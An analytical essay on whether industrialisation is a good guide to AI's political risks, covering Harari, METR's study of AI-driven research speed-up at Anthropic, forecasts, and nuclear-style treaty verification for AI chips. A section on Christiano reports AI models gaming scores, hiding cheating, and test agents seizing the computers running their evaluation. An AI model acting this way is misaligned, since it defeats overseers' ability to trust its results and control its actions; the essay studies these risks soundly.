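Existing voting rights and laws are probably the best protection. Nineteenth-century workers had to win the vote, but most people in today's democracies already have it, and it does not depend on having a job. Governments hesitate to cut pensions, which shows that people can have political influence after they stop working. However, the police and soldiers who uphold election results are pensioners' children and neighbours, and no country has yet shown that votes alone can protect a population whose labour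 nobody needs.

Workers' power did not all come from factories, either. *An overview of arguments for concern about automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that farmers before industrialisation lived too far apart to organise easily and would have starved if they stopped working. Factories brought workers together and made owners depend on them. That is true of Britain, but Russian and Chinese peasants helped to overthrow governments. They succeeded partly because their rulers' armies were also made up of peasants. Robot armies would take away that advantage.

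### A century of change in ten years

Even where people keep their leverage, they need time to use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a scenario in which the last century's discoveries are fitted into the decade after 1925 and politics speeds up as well. Astronauts would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and some 30 former colonies would have become independent and written constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that he and the others involved would have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

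The danger is that AI would speed up some things but not others. People would still need time to sleep, argue and change their minds, and elections would still happen every few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The amount of change that happens during a reform is the length of the reform multiplied by the pace of change:

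| Process | Usual length | Change during it at twice the old pace | At ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US presidential term | 4 years | 8 years' worth | 40 years' worth |
| A slow reform | 30 years | 60 years' worth | 300 years' worth |
| Britain's path from the 1832 Reform Act to equal votes for men and women | 96 years | 192 years' worth | 960 years' worth |

If a reform took 30 years, the world would therefore go through 300 years' worth of change before the reform was finished, and the conditions lawmakers had designed it for would no longer exist.

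Governments can act faster than the table suggests. In spring 2020 Britain took about a month to set up a scheme to pay the wages of workers idled by Covid, which eventually covered more than 11 million jobs. AI could also help officials draft and check laws. But governments can do harm just as quickly. Hitler obtained a law that let him rule without parliament less than two months after becoming chancellor.

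MacAskill and Moorhouse think a tenfold speed-up is likely once AI can replace human researchers. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once the AI total rivals the human one, research effort would grow far faster than it does now. They accept that some fields, such as drug development, would lag because they have to wait for trials, while mathematicians and programmers can make progress by thinking and running software.

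### Why diffusion may take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have far more time. They distinguish between a new AI method, a useful product based on it, and the changes in work and law that let organisations depend on the product. A laboratory can improve its models every few months, but a hospital has to test a product, train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They think AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes could kill people.

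They also warn against judging by the number of users. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI. But most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Critics reply that AI needs much less preparation than electricity did, as Scott Alexander argued in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Workers can start using a chatbot before their employer has a policy on it, as many doctors and lawyers had already done. More capable AI could also do some of the slow preparation itself.

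A more serious weakness in the comparison with electricity is that AI companies can use their own models as soon as they finish training them. If the models speed up AI research, progress could accelerate inside a few companies while hospitals have barely adopted the technology. Slow adoption would protect nurses' jobs and bargaining power for a while, but it would do little to stop a small group from gaining a dangerous lead.

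### How fast AI was moving in late 2026

Adoption figures support both sides. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. That is fast growth, but more than nine in ten firms were still not using AI this way nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. The price of using AI has fallen much faster than adoption has risen. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

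Revenue has grown even as prices fell. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This suggests that customers are using the tools, since they don't usually pay for ones they never use. But a small number of software firms could account for much of the spending. The early 2026 pace also cannot last long, because it would make revenue 64 times as large after two years.

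The most important new evidence comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

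Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they were right, the models improved only about twice as fast. Staff may also have overestimated the gain. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR nevertheless saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

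Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports disagreements within METR's team, and quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, saying that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". While the study was under way, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

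Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's report. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved his middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Five days after the report, he and his colleagues said that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

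They had not expected a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given it a probability of under 4%. The report was the biggest single reason for their new dates, so the report and the new forecasts are far from independent evidence. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, the forecasts are too early as well.

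Other people who take the danger seriously are more cautious about the timing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some forecasters now treat superintelligence that year as expected rather than possible. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in the small AI safety community, most people expect the most extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

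On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are still largely right about ordinary firms, but their account is much less reassuring about AI laboratories. A doubling of progress on benchmarks at one company is far from a tenfold speed-up of all technology, but it is what the early stage of MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario would look like, and it began within a single presidential term. This makes Premise 4, that societies will not learn to use AI well quickly enough, more plausible than it would be if AI spread only as fast as electricity did.

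Workers still have a good deal of leverage in the meantime. Robots have advanced more slowly than software, so states will probably need electricians, drivers and soldiers for some time after they can do without many office workers. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that workers would do better to use that leverage to bargain for something hard to take back, as their predecessors did with the vote, than for a cash payment that depends on the government's goodwill. Such a payment could stop when workers are no longer a threat.

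## How far one historical case can guide a forecast about AI

The idea that workers should bargain early, while states still need them, comes from nineteenth-century Europe. It depends on AI changing politics in roughly the way machines did. Harari's whole argument depends on this too, and nearly all of his evidence comes from industrialisation, which happened only once. How much this one case can show about AI depends on how industry contributed to the empires, totalitarian regimes and world wars, and on whether AI could contribute in the same way.

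### What makes an analogy strong

An argument by analogy starts from two things that are alike in some known ways and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows with an example about Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so this extra similarity makes life on Mars less likely.

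The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions in 1966:

1. The two things resemble each other in ways that people can observe.
2. In the known case, there is a causal link between the shared features and the feature that the argument predicts.
3. No known difference affects anything essential to that link.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, finds these requirements too strict. Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning resembled laboratory sparks in twelve ways, although he knew of no causal link. Bartha requires a clear connection in the known case, causal or not, and no critical difference that would stop that connection from holding in the new case. In Harari's argument, the connection is premise 2, that industry was among the causes of the disasters. The absence of a critical difference is premise 3, that AI is like industry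 in the respects that mattered.

Industry was connected to the disasters in several ways, and each needs its own check.

| Connection in the industrial age | How strong was it? | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons and transport made conquest cheap | Strong in Africa and China, weak in India | Possibly, if a leader gets far enough ahead |
| Factories needed foreign materials and markets | Weak as a motive for most colonies, strong for Japan's attack in 1941 | Partly, for chips, energy and minerals |
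| Governments could watch and deport more people | Strong | Yes, and at much lower cost |
| A rival's growth frightened a state that expected to decline | Fairly strong in 1914 | Only if AI shifts military power quickly |
| States needed huge numbers of workers and soldiers | Strong, and it helped to end several disasters | Perhaps not for much longer |

The comparison therefore supports a warning about surveillance much better than one about wars for raw materials. The last row shows a critical difference in Bartha's sense, but this difference is not reassuring, because it would make a harmful regime harder to remove.

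The encyclopedia also distinguishes between using an analogy to show that an idea deserves investigation and using it to show that the idea has some degree of probability. Franklin thought his prediction was probable but still called for a test, ending with "Let the experiment be made." Harari's argument easily shows that the possibility of a repeat deserves investigation. But nobody can test his forecast by experiment, so it has to depend more on the analogy than Franklin's prediction did.

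In Aristotle's account, an argument from one example depends on a general rule. To argue that Athens should not fight Thebes, a speaker recalls that the Thebans' war against the neighbouring Phocians went badly. He infers that fighting neighbours is bad and applies that rule to Athens. Harari similarly infers from the industrial age that societies learn to use powerful technology through disastrous experiments, and applies that rule to AI. A single case does little to support a rule that broad.

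### How leaders reason from history

Political leaders often reason by historical analogy under pressure. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews and declassified documents to study why the United States went to war in Vietnam. He concluded that officials used comparisons with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, often badly, to make their decisions and not just to justify them afterwards.

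The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May collected many such mistakes in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to The New York Review of Books, President Truman saw the North Korean invasion of 1950 as a repeat of the aggression of the 1930s. The comparison gave him a reason to drive the invaders out of South Korea, but not to invade the North. He invaded the North too, and China entered the war. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu reminded President Ford of the 1918 epidemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came.

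Neustadt and May advised officials to separate what they knew from what was unclear and what they presumed, and then to list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, adds that May wanted at least three of each before anyone relied on a comparison. But even a long list can mislead. In 1965 the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy listed many differences between America's position in Vietnam and that of France in 1954, when France was close to defeat. A comparison with France in 1950, early in its war, would have been much less comforting.

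A forecast about AI depends on which year of the industrial age we compare the present to. At Davos, Harari compared it to the 1830s, which would leave decades before the worst dangers. If 2026 is more like 1910, governments have far less time.

We also have some reason to be suspicious of how easily the industrial comparison comes to mind. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, summarises the political scientist Robert Jervis's finding that politicians prefer analogies from their own experience, their generation's formative events or the last war. Mumford adds to this list events that everybody knows, such as the Munich agreement. Hitler, Stalin and the world wars are so well known that people would probably think of them whether or not they fitted AI.

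### The printing press and Harari's critics

A second case would strengthen the argument, and Harari offers the printing press, which he connects to the witch hunts. In Knack's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), he says that religious wars also filled the 200 years between Gutenberg's invention and the Enlightenment, and that the period's bestseller was *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual for finding and torturing witches.

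Martin Luther's pamphlets and his German Bible sold far more copies than *The Hammer of Witches*, which went more than fifty years without a new edition after 1520. The worst witch hunts came a century or more after Gutenberg. Printing clearly helped Luther's ideas spread, and religious wars followed. But Europeans had fought over religion before, and the wars of this period were also about territory and the power of princes. As in the first case, it is therefore hard to say how much of the harm the technology caused.

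Errors like this are why some historians distrust Harari. Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, calls his alarm about AI the product of "shallow scholarship". He notes that *Sapiens* warned about the climate, while Harari's next book, *Homo Deus*, warned about information technology. If a writer finds a new catastrophe in every book, readers have a reason to discount the latest one, but the pattern is weak evidence about whether the latest warning is right. Ferguson also uses historical analogies himself, and has often compared the rivalry between America and China to the Cold War. A reviewer in The Daily Economy (*Icarus to AI*) enjoyed *Sapiens* on a first reading but liked it much less after assigning it to a class and reading it carefully. The reviewer also objects that *Nexus* treats AI as one identifiable thing, when it is a collection of mostly incremental inventions. This objection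 is more direct, because a collection of small inventions might not cause any single great transition.

### A longer list of harmful transitions

The AI risk researcher David Manheim looks for more cases in a LessWrong post, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026). He is responding to people who take comfort in the idea that AI will resemble earlier technologies. He argues that the largest transitions eventually made life better but first harmed most of the people they affected.

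Agriculture produced more food, but he says it also led to about ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Industrialisation brought dangerous work, pollution and disease, and death rates rose in the fast-growing towns. He exaggerates when he says that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840. Roughly a third of *workers* were in manufacturing of any kind, including small workshops. Official returns for 1839 recorded about 420,000 factory workers in a population of around 18 million.

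To find other cases, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations. The list added three to his own two:

- **Writing**, which first helped rulers to tax people and control their labour.
- **Metalworking, especially iron**, which improved both ploughs and weapons. Manheim finds this case less clear.
- **Electricity, telecommunications and computing**, which brought surveillance and displaced workers.

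His case against them came from ChatGPT, which listed only benefits when he first asked about their near-term effects. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people it first affected, and got the answer he was looking for. He acknowledges that this was a leading question and warns that the sample is tiny.

Manheim accepts that some technologies did good from the start, such as vaccines, modern sanitation, refrigerators and bicycles. He thinks this is because they help people directly, whereas technologies that change production or coordination tend to help the powerful first. AI belongs to both groups, since it can diagnose patients and help a government monitor its citizens. His explanation is plausible, but he worked it out after seeing the exceptions, so they cannot be used to test it.

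One commenter on the post also pointed out that child labour was normal before factories, and that deaths had outnumbered births in large cities since Roman times. Some of the harm Manheim attributes to industry would therefore have happened anyway. The same commenter thought electricity and the telephone had spread fairly smoothly.

Manheim's forecast is more cautious than his title. He gives odds of 2:1, or about 67%, that people in 2040 will widely agree there was a period when AI was clearly doing more harm than good. The forecast applies only if enthusiasts for superintelligence agree at that time that it has brought at least a moderately good future. A few years of mass unemployment could fulfil this forecast without any country invading another, so it gives little support to the claim that AI will bring back empire, totalitarianism and world war.

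### How the choice of cases changes the number

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a starting probability. A simple formula shows how much depends on choosing it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened in *s* out of *n* past cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is:

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

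In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that societies eventually learned to govern all seven of the upheavals he considers: writing, printing, the Black Death, the exchange of people, crops and diseases after Columbus, industrialisation, nuclear weapons and the internet.

| Cases | How many went badly | Chance that the next one does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 0 | 50% |
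| Industrialisation | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Agriculture and industrialisation | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Manheim's five, all counted as harmful | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| The same five, with only agriculture and industrialisation counted as harmful | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| Manheim's five, plus vaccines, sanitation and infection control | 5 of 8 | 60% |
| Makrehchi's seven, where only a permanent loss of control counts | 0 of 7 | 11% |

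Someone could therefore defend any number from 11% to 86% without getting a single historical fact wrong.

None of these figures is reliable as a forecast. The formula gives 50% before any cases are counted, because Laplace assumed that every rate of disaster from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Counting industrialisation raises that figure by only 17 percentage points. Even if Laplace's assumption were right, one bad case out of one would leave the rate very uncertain, with a 90% chance that it lies somewhere between about 22% and 97%.

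The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, random draws from a single population. Manheim and Harari chose their cases partly because they went badly, and the cases affected one another, since farming made cities possible and cities made factories possible. People also disagree about which cases went badly. Harari says printing led to disaster, while Makrehchi says societies absorbed it. ChatGPT suggested to Manheim that printing was one of the beneficial exceptions, and he disagreed.

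Most importantly, the formula leaves out everything people know about AI itself. A forecaster would normally adjust the starting number to account for this evidence. Manheim accepts that the adjustments could easily outweigh the starting number, because there are so few cases and they differ so much.

### Whether the disasters were accidents

Another difficulty is that Harari himself thinks the industrial age could have gone differently. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview where he calls communism a failed experiment, he also says that the communist takeover of Russia was extremely unlikely, and that anyone who predicted in 1914 that Lenin would hold power within three years would have seemed "utterly crazy". He thinks small changes could have prevented the Third Reich and the Holocaust too. If he is right, industry alone cannot have made either outcome likely.

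He partly answers this objection in the same conversation. He says that once Europeans had the ships of the late fifteenth century, somebody was almost certain to reach America soon. But he thinks it mattered enormously who got there first, and that the world would have been completely different if it had been an Ottoman captain. Technology might similarly make some disaster likely without determining which one. Russian history offers some support for this. In February 1914 the former interior minister Pyotr Durnovo warned the tsar that a war with Germany could end in social revolution, a warning he could give without knowing that Lenin would lead it.

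If a new technology makes ten different disasters possible, each with an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Any one of them would look like a freak event afterwards, even though at least one disaster had been more likely than not.

But the twentieth-century disasters were not independent. Without the First World War, the Bolsheviks would probably not have taken power, and neither would Mussolini or Hitler. The Second World War in Europe and China's Great Leap Forward followed from those events. If ten disasters all depend on one war that has a 20% chance of starting, the chance that any of them happens is at most 20%. Apart from empire, which was well under way before 1914, the record may be closer to one disaster with many consequences than to a series of separate failures.

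A prediction of "some disaster" would also come true in almost any century. The Thirty Years' War in central Europe and the Taiping Rebellion in China were catastrophes that owed little or nothing to local industrial technology. To show that new technology makes disaster more likely, Harari would need evidence that disasters are more common during great transitions than at other times, but wars between great powers became rarer as Europe industrialised. The better-supported claim is that industry made the disasters larger and faster. That is still a reason to worry about AI, because more powerful technology could make an ordinary political failure much more destructive.

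Harari's argument works better as a warning than as a prediction, because he resists the idea that the disasters were inevitable. "If it would've been inevitable, then what can you do?" he asks Fridman. He points out that Germany, Italy and Japan all became prosperous after losing the war, so they had never needed to fight it.

### What survivors can see

Harari's point that the dead cannot tell their side of the story applies mainly to the worst outcomes. Suppose one kind of transition kills everybody 10% of the time and another kills everybody 90% of the time. Survivors of either kind would find that their ancestors had always survived, so they could not tell from the record which kind they had lived through. They could learn more from the record about smaller disasters, because a world war leaves survivors who can count the dead. The eighty years since 1945 without a nuclear war are some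 evidence that the danger was limited, because such a war would probably have left many people alive who knew it had happened.

Makrehchi's list shows that survivors can also misjudge the disasters they do record. He says that states and markets absorbed the upheaval that followed Columbus. European states did, but in the Americas, disease and conquest killed most of the population within about a century and a half, perhaps as much as 90%, and destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires.

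Memory can also make technology look too dangerous, because technologies that spread without much trouble, such as the refrigerator, rarely come up in arguments about the fate of civilisation. Cases collected from well-known history will therefore include too many disasters and no extinctions, and there is no reliable way to correct for both errors at once.

### Nuclear weapons and electricity

People who compare AI with something other than industrialisation often reach a different forecast. Those who expect gradual adaptation usually choose electricity, which changed nearly every industry over decades and never caused a world war on its own. But electricity looks harmless only to someone who separates it from the rest of industrialisation and blames the disasters on something else. Edison's first central power station opened in 1882, two years before European governments met in Berlin to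 agree rules for dividing up Africa, and electricity helped to supply the armies of both world wars.

If AI resembles nuclear weapons, the danger would probably be concentrated in a few governments and a few moments of crisis. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear comparison to draw lessons for AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies develop most of it, and experts disagree more about how dangerous it is.

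Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails. We learn something by finding out that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why. Comparisons with industrialisation can help in the same way. Asking why Portugal's officers could bring down a dictatorship in 1974 shows what a country might lose if machines replaced its army.

Makrehchi recommends comparing AI with nuclear weapons for the risk of catastrophe, with industrialisation for changes in work, and with earlier computing for how AI will spread. That is sensible as long as people decide in advance which comparison applies to which question, because otherwise they can always find one that fits what has already happened.

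He also proposes five tests of whether AI still behaves like earlier technologies, much as Neustadt and May recommended asking what new evidence would change a person's mind. One test is whether AI systems substantially improve their own development without human oversight. The evidence on this has become less reassuring since he wrote. METR found that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, so AI is now improving AI, although people still direct the work.

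### A technology that makes decisions

All of these comparisons may miss the most important difference, which is that AI could make its own decisions. In *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), an interview for the Spanish newspaper *El País*, Harari says that a knife cannot decide whether to cut a salad or hurt someone, and that atomic energy does not decide whether to destroy a city or produce electricity. In *Nexus*, according to The Daily Economy, he says that the Hiroshima bomb "couldn't decide anything". An AI weapon could choose its own target. It could also invent, as Google's AlphaGo did in 2016 when it beat a champion at the board game Go by playing in a way that no human had.

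Steam engines helped people build better steam engines, but they never designed one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and argues that limits inferred from earlier technologies would then no longer apply.

During 2026 Harari increasingly warned that people will lose control. He told *The Economist* that "in ten years" people will probably understand an AI-run financial system about as well as cows and chickens understand the human one (Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*). In the same interview he said that people still pull the trigger in war but AI increasingly selects the targets, according to Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*. He predicted that AI would take control within ten years, but said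 this was not inevitable. He told Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, that humanity could destroy itself mentally while cities and businesses carried on as normal (*Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide* (2026)).

The comparison with cows is also an analogy, and it overlooks a critical difference between cows and people, who built the financial system and can close it down. In May 2010 automated trading helped send American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. Prices soon recovered, and regulators then introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Few of the people who benefit from those rules understand the trading programs, but they don't need to as long as somebody who does has the authority to stop the programs. Harari's fear becomes realistic if no human understands the system, or if stopping it would do so much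 damage that nobody dares.

If AI does act for itself, industrialisation is the wrong precedent. Manheim suggests using the arrival of a new and smarter species as the reference class instead. The only close example is our own species and the Neanderthals, who died out. Harari told Fridman that early humans were not individually superior to Neanderthals and won because they could cooperate in much larger numbers. Copies of an AI system might also cooperate very well. But this is again a single case, and researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared.

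Rulers have always relied on armed people, so human history already contains instruments that made their own decisions. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, as-Salih Ayyub, distrusted many of his other troops, so he bought large numbers of slave soldiers, known as Mamluks. Within months of his death they killed his heir, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. This is a fairly exact precedent for Harari's complaint, which Antena 3 put in its headline, that people are building gods and expecting them to be slaves. However, the Mamluks still needed living Egyptians to grow food and pay taxes, while an AI system might not need people for this.

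### Christiano's warning

A prominent recent warning about loss of control hardly uses history. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody, including the American president, could stop them.

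Christiano says no reference class or quantitative model exists for an AI takeover, so any number is a subjective opinion. He thinks a takeover would be about 50% likely if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he expects the real chance to be lower because they will take more care. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Infobae also repeats Gizmodo's observation that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that.

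His case depends on how companies train AI. They reward models for high scores, which he argues produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. In one incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their evaluation. The agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize wider power, as they would in a real takeover attempt.

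Christiano's probability depends heavily on how quickly AI could go from cheating on tests to the much harder task of defeating governments. He thinks this could happen very quickly. He cites a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours each, of which AI completed about 40% acceptably by November, up from under 2% a year earlier. His evidence has a clear advantage over Harari's because it comes from AI itself. Researchers can repeat the tests, change the training and see whether the cheating stops, but they can't run such experiments on nineteenth-century history.

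If Christiano is right, human misrule may matter less than Harari's historical examples suggest, because people might lose control before any government could build a lasting AI dictatorship. But misrule could also cause that loss of control. As-Salih Ayyub bought the Mamluks because he did not trust the soldiers he had, and a ruler who replaced his army with AI for the same reason would similarly risk losing power to it.

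## Safeguards between states

A ruler who replaced his army with AI would endanger his neighbours as well as himself. Because they have no vote in his country, they would have to restrain him from outside. Governments have tried to limit one another's weapons for more than a century, with mixed results, and most proposals for AI borrow from that history. The proposals address three dangers: one country could come to dominate the others, fear of such domination could start a war, and AI could change too fast for anyone to correct mistakes.

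| Safeguard | Danger it mainly addresses | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections | War and domination | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Threat of sabotage | Domination | Nuclear deterrence, and attacks on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites |
| Pooling and sharing | Domination | Airbus, and the Marshall Plan of 1948–52 |
| Slower development | Too little time | Naval limits of 1922, and the nuclear test pause of 1958–61 |
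| Talks and crisis lines | War by mistake | Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 |

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up its stockpile of about nine, but only once international controls were working. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material, and its inspectors would look for secret mines and plants. Countries that cheated would face punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

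Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would stop making bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and governments would work out the controls separately. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

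The two sides disagreed most about who should give something up first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors and stopped its own programme while America still had bombs and could change its mind. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Neither side could rely on the other's promise, and the same problem makes preventive war tempting. A better plan might have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and probably wanted a bomb whatever the terms. The Americans also felt little urgency. General Leslie Groves, who had run their bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up.

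An AI treaty could fail in the same way. If the United States proposed worldwide limits now, China would have to admit inspectors while America kept most of the world's AI chips. Small steps that both sides take together are easier to accept. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 medium-range missiles over three years while each side's inspectors watched. But both countries already had large numbers of these missiles, and neither expected them to bring lasting dominance.

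### What nuclear inspectors achieved

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was less ambitious than Baruch's plan. The five countries that had already tested bombs could keep them, though they promised to negotiate disarmament. Every other country that joined promised not to build nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology in return.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check this mostly by bookkeeping. Each country declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. They leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, since either is roughly enough for one bomb.

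President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Besides the original five, these are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which left it. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and American pressure ended secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

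The inspectors' record is also mixed. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a large secret programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had missed it because they checked only what Iraq declared. A stronger agreement in 1997 gave them access to undeclared places in countries that accept it. In North Korea, they caught a false declaration in 1992 but could not make the government stop. It expelled them ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections can warn other governments but do not determine how they respond. In Iran, inspectors were still visiting the main enrichment sites when Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025.

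### How an AI agreement might be verified

Inspectors could count chips much as they count uranium. One company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips, so a register could begin at the factory. But an AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. And because the same data centre can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

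A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how strict such rules might have to be. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require governments to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI has estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 used around 500 times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

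The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each chip. An H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which gives these times for reaching the limit:

| Number of H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | About a month |
| 100,000 | About 7 hours |
| 660,000 | About an hour |

The last row is Epoch AI's middle estimate of the computing power of the chips that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A register started now would therefore begin with an enormous gap, and inspectors would have to find those chips or persuade China to declare them.

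*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent kinds of check. Some use security features inside the chips, others use separate devices that inspectors attach to them, and the rest rely on people, including whistleblowers. Together with older methods such as satellite photographs, checks of this sort could work as follows:

- **Finding the sites.** A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as a city, so satellites and power records would reveal it. A site with 1,000 chips could fit inside an ordinary office building.
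- **Locating the chips.** A chip can exchange timed signals with servers whose position is known, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. A government that wanted to cheat would not install it.
- **Accounting for chip time.** Operators would declare every large job, and inspectors would check that the jobs add up to the work the chips could have done.
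- **Repeating the work.** Developers would save a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether they got the same result.
- **Talking to staff.** Engineers would have protected ways to report a secret project.

The accounting of chip time would have to be very accurate. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could hide a forbidden training run in 1% of their time. Spot checks of declared training runs can rely on a small sample. If a developer had falsified 1% of a run, rerunning 300 random segments would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. Spot checks would not detect an undeclared run, however, so inspectors would also need the accounting.

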